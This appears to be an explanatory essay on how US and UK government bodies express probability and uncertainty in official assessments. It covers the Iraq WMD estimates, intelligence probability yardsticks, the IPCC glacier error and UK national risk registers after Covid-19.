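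Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, arguing that political appointees could use it to suppress findings they disliked. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended it as a response to falling public trust and to results that other researchers could not reproduce. Both arguments can be right, because even sound standards can do harm if the officials applying them have an interest in the result.

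Under one clause, agencies should not rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. This matters particularly for catastrophic risks because a catastrophe is usually highly unlikely in any given year. An appointee could therefore use the clause to exclude the danger that an assessment exists to describe. The exception for pertinent scenarios would also allow the danger to be included, and the appointee decides which reading to apply.

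### The Energy Department's climate report

Two months after the order, the Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which questioned how severe global warming would be. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked the report's five authors, known as the Climate Working Group, soon after the White House had dismissed over 400 researchers who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the sixth. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions.

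Federal employees reviewed the draft, but the department did not name them. The department took public comments after publication, and more than 85 climate scientists sent a critique of about 450 pages. Dessler, one of the critique's organisers, writes in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026) that it mainly found selective quotation, omission of contrary results and simple errors. He also calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda", so he is not a neutral judge. In September 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, separately reviewed the evidence and concluded that the endangerment finding had been accurate and that the case for it had since grown stronger.

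Two opponents, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 instead of the Information Quality Act. The 1972 act requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership, open meetings and public records. The department disbanded the group in September 2025. The government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law, and Judge William Young ordered it to hand over the group's records within two weeks, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported. In January 2026 he also made it disclose the names of the federal reviewers.

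On 30 January the judge declared that the 1972 law applied to the group. According to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he was satisfied that releasing the records had remedied the harm, and he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it. He ruled on how the department had obtained its advice, not on whether the advice was correct. In February the EPA revoked the endangerment finding anyway, relying on legal arguments about its powers. In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the authors had told him about a revised report. Dessler wants the authors to answer each criticism in writing, as scientists do in peer review and as the 2004 bulletin requires for highly influential assessments.

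### The proposed amendment to the National Climate Assessment

The Climate Working Group had also drafted a *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, in which it accused the 2023 assessment of violating the 2025 order, which did not exist when the assessment came out. In August 2026 the White House science office proposed an official amendment to the assessment, with "Gold Standard Science" in its subtitle. The office invited comments until 9 September, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan to amend the Fifth National* (2026), although the administration had taken the assessment offline a year earlier.

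The amendment targets the assessment's highest emissions scenarios. A supporter quoted in The Daily Wire's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares for Real World Policy* said that these began as stress tests for climate models and came to be treated as the expected future. In the main scenario at issue, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, concedes that this is unlikely, citing projections with a median of 5.1 and only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. But he points out that the assessment already calls this scenario "Very High", and that its "Very Low" scenario is even less likely.

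Kopp, who helped organise the critique of the Energy Department's report, wants the amendment withdrawn. Researchers use the high scenario to learn what 4°C of warming would do, and lower emissions could also produce 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Discarding the scenario would therefore remove evidence about a plausible danger. The amendment's supporters have a point about presentation, since the label "Very High" describes the emissions but not how likely they are. Printing the probability beside each scenario would fix that without removing anything.

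The procedure is harder to defend. In September, California's attorney general objected that the amendment did not name its authors or reviewers and appeared not to have been peer reviewed. His *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* adds that the amendment has features of a text written with AI. Under the bulletin, the original assessment counted as highly influential and had to meet the strictest review rules. If the science office adopts the amendment without such a review, opponents can file a request for correction, but the office itself would decide the request.

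## From 2002: standards for stating probability after errors on Iraq and the climate

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was more likely than not.

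In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA, Kent proposed tying a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers would not notice the definitions. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, and American agencies had no binding one until this century.

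### How the Iraq estimates lost their caveats

In the autumn of 2002, the American and British governments were arguing for action against Iraq, and both published intelligence about its weapons. The American agencies wrote a classified estimate in October, and the CIA released a public version. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and three nerve agents. The public version dropped the words "We assess that". It also omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, according to a news report on the Global Policy Forum website.

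The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in July 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee found that the public version left out important dissents, overstated what the agencies knew about stockpiles and in one place included threatening language that was not in the classified text. It concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

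The British government's dossier of September 2002 said that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In his foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons. Some specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had wanted to introduce the 45-minute claim with "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge". Intelligence officials thought the claim probably referred to battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004. The Independent quoted its finding that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, should not have used the claim without explaining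 what it was thought to mean. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the review also called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the committee's warnings about thin intelligence clear enough.

Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. The classified estimates were wrong too, so keeping their caveats in the public version would not have made it right. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the main American judgements overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. The committee also found that the agencies had not properly explained the uncertainty to policymakers, who could read the classified text. The public received a poor estimate without the caveats that might have led readers to doubt it.

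### Directive 203 and the British yardstick

In December 2004 the US Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. The same law required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments", according to researchers at the National Intelligence University. It also required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the objectivity of analysis, as ODNI's *Objectivity* explains. The office issued its rules for analysis in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

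The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, later amended), sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or analytical method. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, say whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports, and consider other explanations. This last step is especially important, according to the directive, when an unlikely event would have a large impact. The other four standards are relevance, clear argument, accurate judgements and useful charts.

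The standard on uncertainty gives analysts seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). It also separates likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50% estimate of the chance of a coup. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

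British Defence Intelligence developed a similar scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that dates from 2005, now maintains it. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven terms, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more). Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* records evidence from Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee when it prepared the dossier. He said that since the Butler Review the front page of every assessment had also set out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

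### One sentence rewritten

Under the British standards, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025). The American public version of 2002 gave only the hypothesis, that "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical weapons. A version that also follows Directive 203 might read:

> Iraq has likely (55–80%) produced mustard gas or nerve agents since UN inspectors left in December 1998. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile and rely heavily on satellite images of trucks at weapons depots. The trucks may have been there for other reasons.

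The probability and the confidence level are invented for this example. With them, a reader can see a 20–45% chance that Iraq produced nothing, and a journalist can ask about the trucks. But the rules do not ensure that an analyst chooses the right probability band. The classified estimate of 2002 expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons. Analysts who were that sure could have written "very likely", followed every rule about wording and still been wrong.

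Marcoci and colleagues point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that Directive 203 assumes that evaluators can apply its standards consistently, that the standards cover the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. Some of them tested the first assumption in a 2019 study in which 15 raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but their pooled scores were reliable, so the researchers advised using at least three raters for each report. The study does not show that reports with high scores are more often right.

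It is also unclear how often analysts use the table. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, one former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a "tiny percentage" used it. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) credit the directive with a modest improvement, mainly because readers can compare different agencies' conclusions more easily.

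### The ombudsman's position

American analysts who think someone has distorted a judgement for political reasons can complain to ODNI's ombudsman, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. The ombudsman cannot hold another position in ODNI but reports to one of its deputy directors. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". In *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), she adds that Directive 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who can suppress their work.

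Events since 2025 have tested this arrangement. The National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government had not sent the gang Tren de Aragua into the United States, which undercut the administration's legal case for deportations. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, then dismissed the council's acting chair. The CIA later retracted 19 finished reports, citing the objectivity standards. In June 2026 a new acting director removed about 50 people from ODNI within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He dismissed the head of mission integration, to whom the ombudsman reports, and at least 21 of the council's career staff, according to Curlee and Feinberg. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee accepts that its review of an earlier assessment of Russian election interference found some real faults.

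The effect on analysts is hard to measure. The CIA ombudsman's annual survey found a significant rise in the number of employees worried about political influence, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The agency has not published the results, and the number of respondents is unclear. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, told Reuters that there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write about controversial topics (The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*).

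### The climate panel and the glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments for which scientists assess published research. Its 2001 assessment introduced a likelihood scale, but the panel's working groups used different methods. In the 2007 assessment, the group on physical science mostly stated likelihood, while the group on impacts mostly stated confidence.

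The 2007 report on impacts overstated a danger, unlike the official statements on reactors and beef. Its chapter on Asia said that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article. The next sentence said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas seem to come from a 1996 paper about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and that paper gave the year as 2350. A table in the same chapter said that one glacier had retreated by 135 metres a year. It had actually retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but someone had apparently divided by 21.

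Several reviewers had seen problems. The Japanese government asked what level of likelihood the authors meant, and another reviewer noticed that the glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres in the same year. The authors did not trace the date to its source, and the review editors, who were responsible for seeing that authors dealt with comments, did not make them do so. The Lewis review had found much the same weakness in the American reactor study. Governments did not catch the error either, because the date was not in the summary that they approve line by line.

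In November 2009 an Indian government paper disputed claims that the glaciers were rapidly disappearing. The panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel withdrew the passage. Four glaciologists, led by Graham Cogley, calculated in a letter to *Science* that for the ice to disappear by 2035, it would have to melt about 25 times as fast as it had between 1960 and 1999.

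### The 2010 review and the panel's guidance

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. A committee under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, reported in August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended stronger powers for review editors, clearer rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and a faster response to errors.

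The committee also found that authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. One was that farm yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. High confidence in such a statement tells readers very little, because almost any outcome, even a fall of 2%, would be consistent with it.

The panel's own experts had drafted new guidance in July 2010, and the panel used it for its fifth assessment and its sixth, which it completed in 2023. Authors first judge the amount and quality of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how consistent it is (low, medium or high agreement). They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They add a likelihood only if they can support a probability, and their confidence in it is high or very high unless they say otherwise. Under these rules, the glacier claim would probably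 have received low confidence and no likelihood.

Under the guidance, authors should also describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, which matter for decisions such as planning a city's flood defences. The sixth assessment gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, so the chance of a rise outside that range could be as high as one in three. The assessment added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because ice sheets are poorly understood.

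In 2011 the panel adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report one, but it must be a mistake that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, not a disagreement or something discovered later. The leaders of the responsible working group assess the claim with the authors, and the panel publishes any correction. The people responsible for the report therefore help decide whether it was wrong, as also happens under the US Information Quality Act.

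The climate panel and the intelligence agencies still define the same words differently:

| Term | Kent's proposal, 1964 | US agencies | British agencies | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" or "probable" | 63–87% | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 66–100% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–40% | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Lowest band | 2–12% | 1–5% | up to about 5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 10% chance is "unlikely" in a climate report but not in an American or British intelligence assessment. The lowest probability bands are also too wide for comparing catastrophes. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both a risk of one in 25 and a risk of one in a billion. National risk registers divide low probabilities more finely.

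### How readers understand the words

In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how 223 volunteers understood the climate panel's probability terms. The volunteers read sentences from the 2007 assessment and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, with probabilities that were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The table helped little, but printing the range beside the word brought answers closer to the official meaning. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages.

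Careless answers may explain part of this shift towards the middle, because someone who misreads a phrase that means 90–100% has far more room to answer too low than too high. Carelessness does not explain why printing the ranges helped.

In a 2019 experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding numbers to the terms in Directive 203. Among 924 online participants, an average of 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when people saw only the words, and 66% did when the numbers followed in brackets. Definitions that readers had to click on or hover over did not help much.

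PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. Printing a range beside the word, as in "likely (55–75%)", largely avoids this problem because it shows how imprecise the judgement is. It also spares readers from looking for a table.

### Calibration on common and rare events

Fixed definitions also allow researchers to check forecasts later. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa with what happened. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, and about 94% were on the right side of 50%. Calibration was also good. The analysts' errors were mostly on the side of caution, so events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast.

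This is better than the Iraq estimates would suggest. Barnes had managed the unit, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the study, although checking the forecasts against events limited how much he could flatter his staff. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some questions were probably easy, such as whether a secure government would last another few months.

Even excellent results of this kind are weak evidence that analysts can forecast catastrophes accurately. The usual measure of calibration squares the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, then averages the result across all forecasts. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance to events that happen 73% of the time, and a 1% chance to events that happen 4% of the time. Both gaps are three percentage points, so each forecast adds the same small amount to the error score, even though the first error hardly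 matters and the second understates a danger by a factor of four.

Forecasting units also usually make too few forecasts of rare events to expose the mistake. If a unit gives a 1% chance to 50 unrelated events that each really have a 4% chance, two will happen on average. But there is a 13% chance that none will and a 40% chance that at most one will, which would look unremarkable for 1% forecasts. If the unit has also made 1,500 forecasts about ordinary politics, these 50 will barely change its overall score either way.

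Analysts who forecast elections and ceasefires can also learn from their mistakes, which is seldom possible for those who estimate the chance of a nuclear war or a severe engineered pandemic. Estimating those risks may also require a different kind of reasoning. A good record on common events is some evidence that analysts are careful with probabilities, but it cannot show whether their 1% estimate for a catastrophe should have been 0.1% or 4%.

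## From 2008: national risk registers and their reviewers

A national risk register is a government's list of the major risks to the country, with the estimated likelihood and impact of each. Britain has published one since 2008. The register is the public version of a classified document, now called the National Security Risk Assessment, which ministers and emergency planners use. The public inquiry into Covid-19 has released parts of the 2019 and 2022 classified editions, so outsiders can now compare what the government told the public about pandemics with what officials told one another.

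### How the British register is made

The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The department responsible for a field owns the risks in it, so the health department owns the pandemic entry. Departments propose risks, and a central unit in the Cabinet Office compares them and challenges the departments' reasoning.

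For each risk, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, then scores how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the choice of scenario as subjective. Panels of experts from inside and outside government review the work, and each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). When the Lords committee examined the process, the government's chief scientific adviser and ministers had to approve the finished assessment.

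The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and damage to essential services. Likelihood also runs from 1 to 5, but the period differs. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, and of an attack over two, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. The same score therefore stands for different yearly chances. If the risk is constant from year to year, the bands work out as follows:

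| Likelihood score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance of an accident or natural hazard | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

A flood with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 9.6% chance of happening within five years and scores 4. An attack with the same yearly chance has a 4% chance of happening within two years, so it scores 3. Someone who compares the scores without checking the periods will think the flood is more likely.

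### How the pandemic entry gets its score

The register plots every risk on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The 2026 edition puts a pandemic at impact 5 and likelihood 4, near the top right corner.

The impact score comes from a scenario in which half the population falls ill. A chapter of the 2022 classified assessment, released as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), adds that 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of 67 million, that means 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead. The scenario assumes that neither the government nor the public slows the disease.

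The likelihood is harder to justify. In 2018 officials told the incoming health secretary that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. That gives a 14% chance over five years, well inside the band for a score of 4. But only one of the three, the influenza of 1918, was as severe as the scenario. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2023) acknowledged that its influenza scenario was "1918-like" and that milder pandemics were more likely. Counting only 1918 gives a chance of 1% a year, or 4.9% over five years, just enough for a score of 3. One such event in a century is too little evidence to choose between the two scores, though the 2026 score may have better evidence behind it.

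British officials also disagree about whether the method suits hypothetical threats. The 2026 guide applies the pandemic score to "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen nobody has yet identified. A month earlier, UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the national public health agency, had used a similar method, but the agency did not think the method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the register scores pandemics as a class while the agency scores particular diseases and expects an unknown disease to behave much like one of those it has described.

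### What the grid hides

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, New Zealand researchers who study national risk assessments, give an example of two risks that are next to each other on a risk grid even though one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other. Gaps this large arise because the bands are wide. Suppose one disaster has a 2% chance of killing 250 people and another has a 10% chance of killing 1,000. Their expected deaths are 5 and 100. The public health agency's scale puts both in the same band for deaths, 201 to 1,000, and in adjacent bands for likelihood, so they would be next to each other on the grid.

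The grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 6% chance of 210 deaths ranks above a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths, because it scores higher for likelihood and the same for impact. But the expected number of deaths is about 13 for the first risk and 49 for the second.

The problem is worst in the top row, which has no upper limit. The agency's highest band for deaths starts at 5,001, so a disaster that kills 6,000 people and a pandemic that kills 840,000 both score 5. If each has a 10% chance, they fall in the same square, although their expected deaths are 600 and 84,000. The register's thresholds may differ from the agency's, and its impact score includes more than deaths, but any scale that stops at 5 will give the same score to some very different catastrophes.

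Officials knew that readers could take the grid too literally, and the foreword to the 2019 assessment asked them to concentrate on planning rather than on where a risk fell. But an internal guide to the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), divided the grid into colours and said that red risks were likely to need specific plans, while planners could deal with the others more generically. The 2019 assessment rated an emerging infectious disease amber, so a planner who followed the guide would have had little reason to write a separate plan for a new coronavirus.

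### Risks that never reach the grid

Under the same guide, a department generally needed evidence of at least a one in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For attacks, it could instead show that someone had the intent and the ability. The guide also gave the threshold as 0.00001%, which is one in 10 million, instead of 0.001%. An outside reader could easily have caught this error, but the guide was not public.

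A minimum likelihood keeps the list short, but it can exclude the largest dangers. Suppose a global catastrophe has a one in 200,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 30 million people in Britain. It falls below the threshold, even though its expected deaths are 150 a year. An accident with a one in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people qualifies, with expected deaths of 10 a year. Officials could also leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it, as is often true of events that have never happened.

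Boyd and Wilson found that national risk assessments seldom include global catastrophes or threats to humanity's survival. They calculated that these risks matter far more than their omission suggests, even if governments heavily discount future harm and count only people alive at the time. The probabilities in such calculations are very uncertain, but a government that omits a risk in effect treats its probability as zero.

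Britain's 2026 register does include some dangers of this kind, including a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. A separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in 2025, covers slower changes such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence. Governments have also begun to assess artificial intelligence on its own.

### The scenarios that missed Covid-19

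Until 2020 British officials planned for two kinds of infectious disease. In their 2019 assessment, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people and that an outbreak of an emerging disease, such as a new coronavirus, could kill 200. By 18 November 2021, Covid-19 had killed 166,730 people in Britain, more than 800 times the estimate for an emerging disease. The toll was about a fifth of the influenza estimate, despite lockdowns, which the influenza scenario did not include.

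The health department had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which public health workers contained. Its expert committee had said in 2013 that an outbreak on that scale was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The 2019 assessment marked the entry as "low confidence" and included a warning that a different airborne disease might not behave like earlier ones. These cautions did not lead anyone to add a larger scenario.

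The classified assessment of 2016 put deaths from an emerging disease at 101 to 1,000. The public register of 2017 gave an even lower figure of "up to 100".

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* called the lack of a pandemic-scale scenario for anything but influenza "a fundamental error". It rejected the argument that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. This finding is easier to make in hindsight, and the inquiry accepted that experts across the Western world had ranked influenza as the greatest danger. The Cabinet Office has also explained that planners expected an influenza plan to work for other airborne diseases. But in 2016 health officials had rehearsed a large MERS outbreak in Britain, in an exercise called Alice, so they had imagined the kind of event that the risk assessment left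 out.

The inquiry also found that between 2008 and 2019 the government repeatedly stated in its risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. It was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Anyone who had asked to see the plan during that period could have exposed the problem.

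### Reviewers inside and outside government

The inquiry identified four other flaws in the government's approach to risk. Officials planned to cope with mass illness and death but not to prevent them. They gave too little thought to how an emergency, or the government's response to it, could set off other emergencies. They also gave too little thought to the people whom poverty or poor health made most vulnerable. And they did not connect the assessment to what the country could do, such as testing people and tracing their contacts.

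Reviewers within government had already pointed out two of these flaws. In October 2013 the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that officials used the assessment unevenly when making decisions about prevention. He raised the problem with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014 and later told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote that the method did not properly capture connections between risks. The head of the central unit agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began within months. No one was required to correct the flaws the advisers had found, and the Lords committee noted that the central unit had no power to audit departments' plans.

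The committee reported in December 2021, after reading the less secret of the two classified versions of the assessment. It judged that the assessment was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it" and was biased against unlikely events with severe effects. The committee also criticised "an unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy", which kept information even from the local responders and companies who would have to deal with an emergency.

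By then the government also had the first external review of the method, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. The Cabinet Office commissioned it in January 2021, 16 years after the first classified assessment, and received the final report that September. The review recommended using several scenarios for each risk, studying how risks interact, and basing decisions more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood.

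The inquiry endorsed all three. Katharine Hammond, who ran the central unit from 2016 to 2020, told it that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios. Her point is fair for a list of some 130 risks, but not for the few that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The advice on likelihood is more debatable. Estimates for rare events are unreliable, as the pandemic entry shows, and a low score does not justify ignoring a catastrophe. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose between protecting against an event it expects once in 30 years and one it expects once in 30,000. If officials stop stating likelihoods, they will still have to make that judgement, and outsiders will find it harder to check.

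### What changed after the reviews

The 2022 assessment replaced the influenza pandemic scenario with a general pandemic scenario, in which the disease could spread by any route. It raised the impact rating of an emerging disease from 3 to 4, although that scenario still describes a contained outbreak, with up to 2,000 cases and a quarter of patients dying. Officials had new guidance on vulnerable groups, but the inquiry found no sign that the assessment dealt with connected risks.

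The UK government replied to the inquiry that it had strengthened the assessment and brought in more external challenge. The public health agency's 2026 assessment includes the kind of scenario that was missing in 2019, a coronavirus pandemic that kills 100,000 people in its first year despite control measures. The register still gives one reasonable worst case for each risk. Deirdre Hine warned in her 2010 review of the swine flu response that people might mistake such a scenario for a prediction. The inquiry repeated her warning and recommended a wider range of scenarios.

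The UK government has moved furthest in reducing secrecy. *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) explained that the register grouped terrorist and other malicious attacks into broad categories to avoid showing their exact positions in the classified version. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that the 2020 register covered 38 risks and the 2023 edition covered 89. In 2023 the government said it had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 guide calls this approach "transparent by default", but adds that some highly sensitive subjects related to conflict are still not published or listed individually.

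Publishing the register helps only if people read and understand it. In April 2021 the statistician David Spiegelhalter told the Lords committee that the register got no media coverage and that "nobody seems to know about it", according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). He called the 2017 edition incomprehensible but thought the 2020 edition, which he had helped to design, was much better. He found it extraordinary that nobody had established how well readers understood grids like the register's. He wanted the government to show the range of possible outcomes and say how good the evidence was. The committee proposed sending households a booklet every two years, modelled on Sweden's *If Crisis or War Comes*. The 2026 register is aimed at emergency planners, businesses and charities, and the government directs households to a separate website.

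### The American assessment of global catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, in which the US Congress defined global catastrophic and existential risk, requires experts to estimate these risks over the next 30 years. This is closer to what Boyd and Wilson found missing. Over 30 years, a danger with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 has a 3% chance of happening, compared with 0.5% over five years.

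RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the first assessment in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered six dangers: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and artificial intelligence. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. Covering six dangers allows more attention to each than a register of 95 does. However, its judgements do not all deserve equal trust, because some dangers, such as eruptions, have a long geological record, while artificial intelligence has no record of catastrophes to draw on.

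The Act also requires a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the plan. Ten years is a long time to wait for the next required report on a subject that changes as quickly as artificial intelligence. The British government revises its classified assessment about every two years, and the Royal Academy of Engineering has advised it to review faster-changing risks more often.

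Publication also affects who can challenge an American assessment, because the Information Quality Act covers only information that agencies have released to the public. In a 2017 appeal, an employee of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, argued that an unpublished risk assessment escapes review. This is one person's account, but Britain's experience gives it some support. Until an inquiry requested the documents, outsiders could not see that the classified figure for emerging diseases was higher than the public one, or that the national SARS plan had probably never existed.

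### Checking old registers against events

A register gives dozens of probabilities for a fixed period, so in principle anyone can compare them with what happened. Suppose 20 unrelated risks each have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. On average, between one and five of them should happen, and if ten did, the estimates would almost certainly be too low. The check is much weaker for rarer events, as it is for intelligence forecasts. If none of 20 risks happened in five years, we would learn very little about whether each had a 0.2% chance or a 1% chance.

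Worst-case scenarios are also hard to score. Covid-19 killed far fewer people than the influenza scenario and far more than the emerging disease scenario, so someone scoring the 2019 assessment strictly would have to record that neither event had happened, even during the worst pandemic for a century. Officials could avoid this by publishing the chance that a disease will kill more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people. Deaths would either pass each threshold or not, and the probabilities together would show the spread of outcomes that Spiegelhalter asked for.

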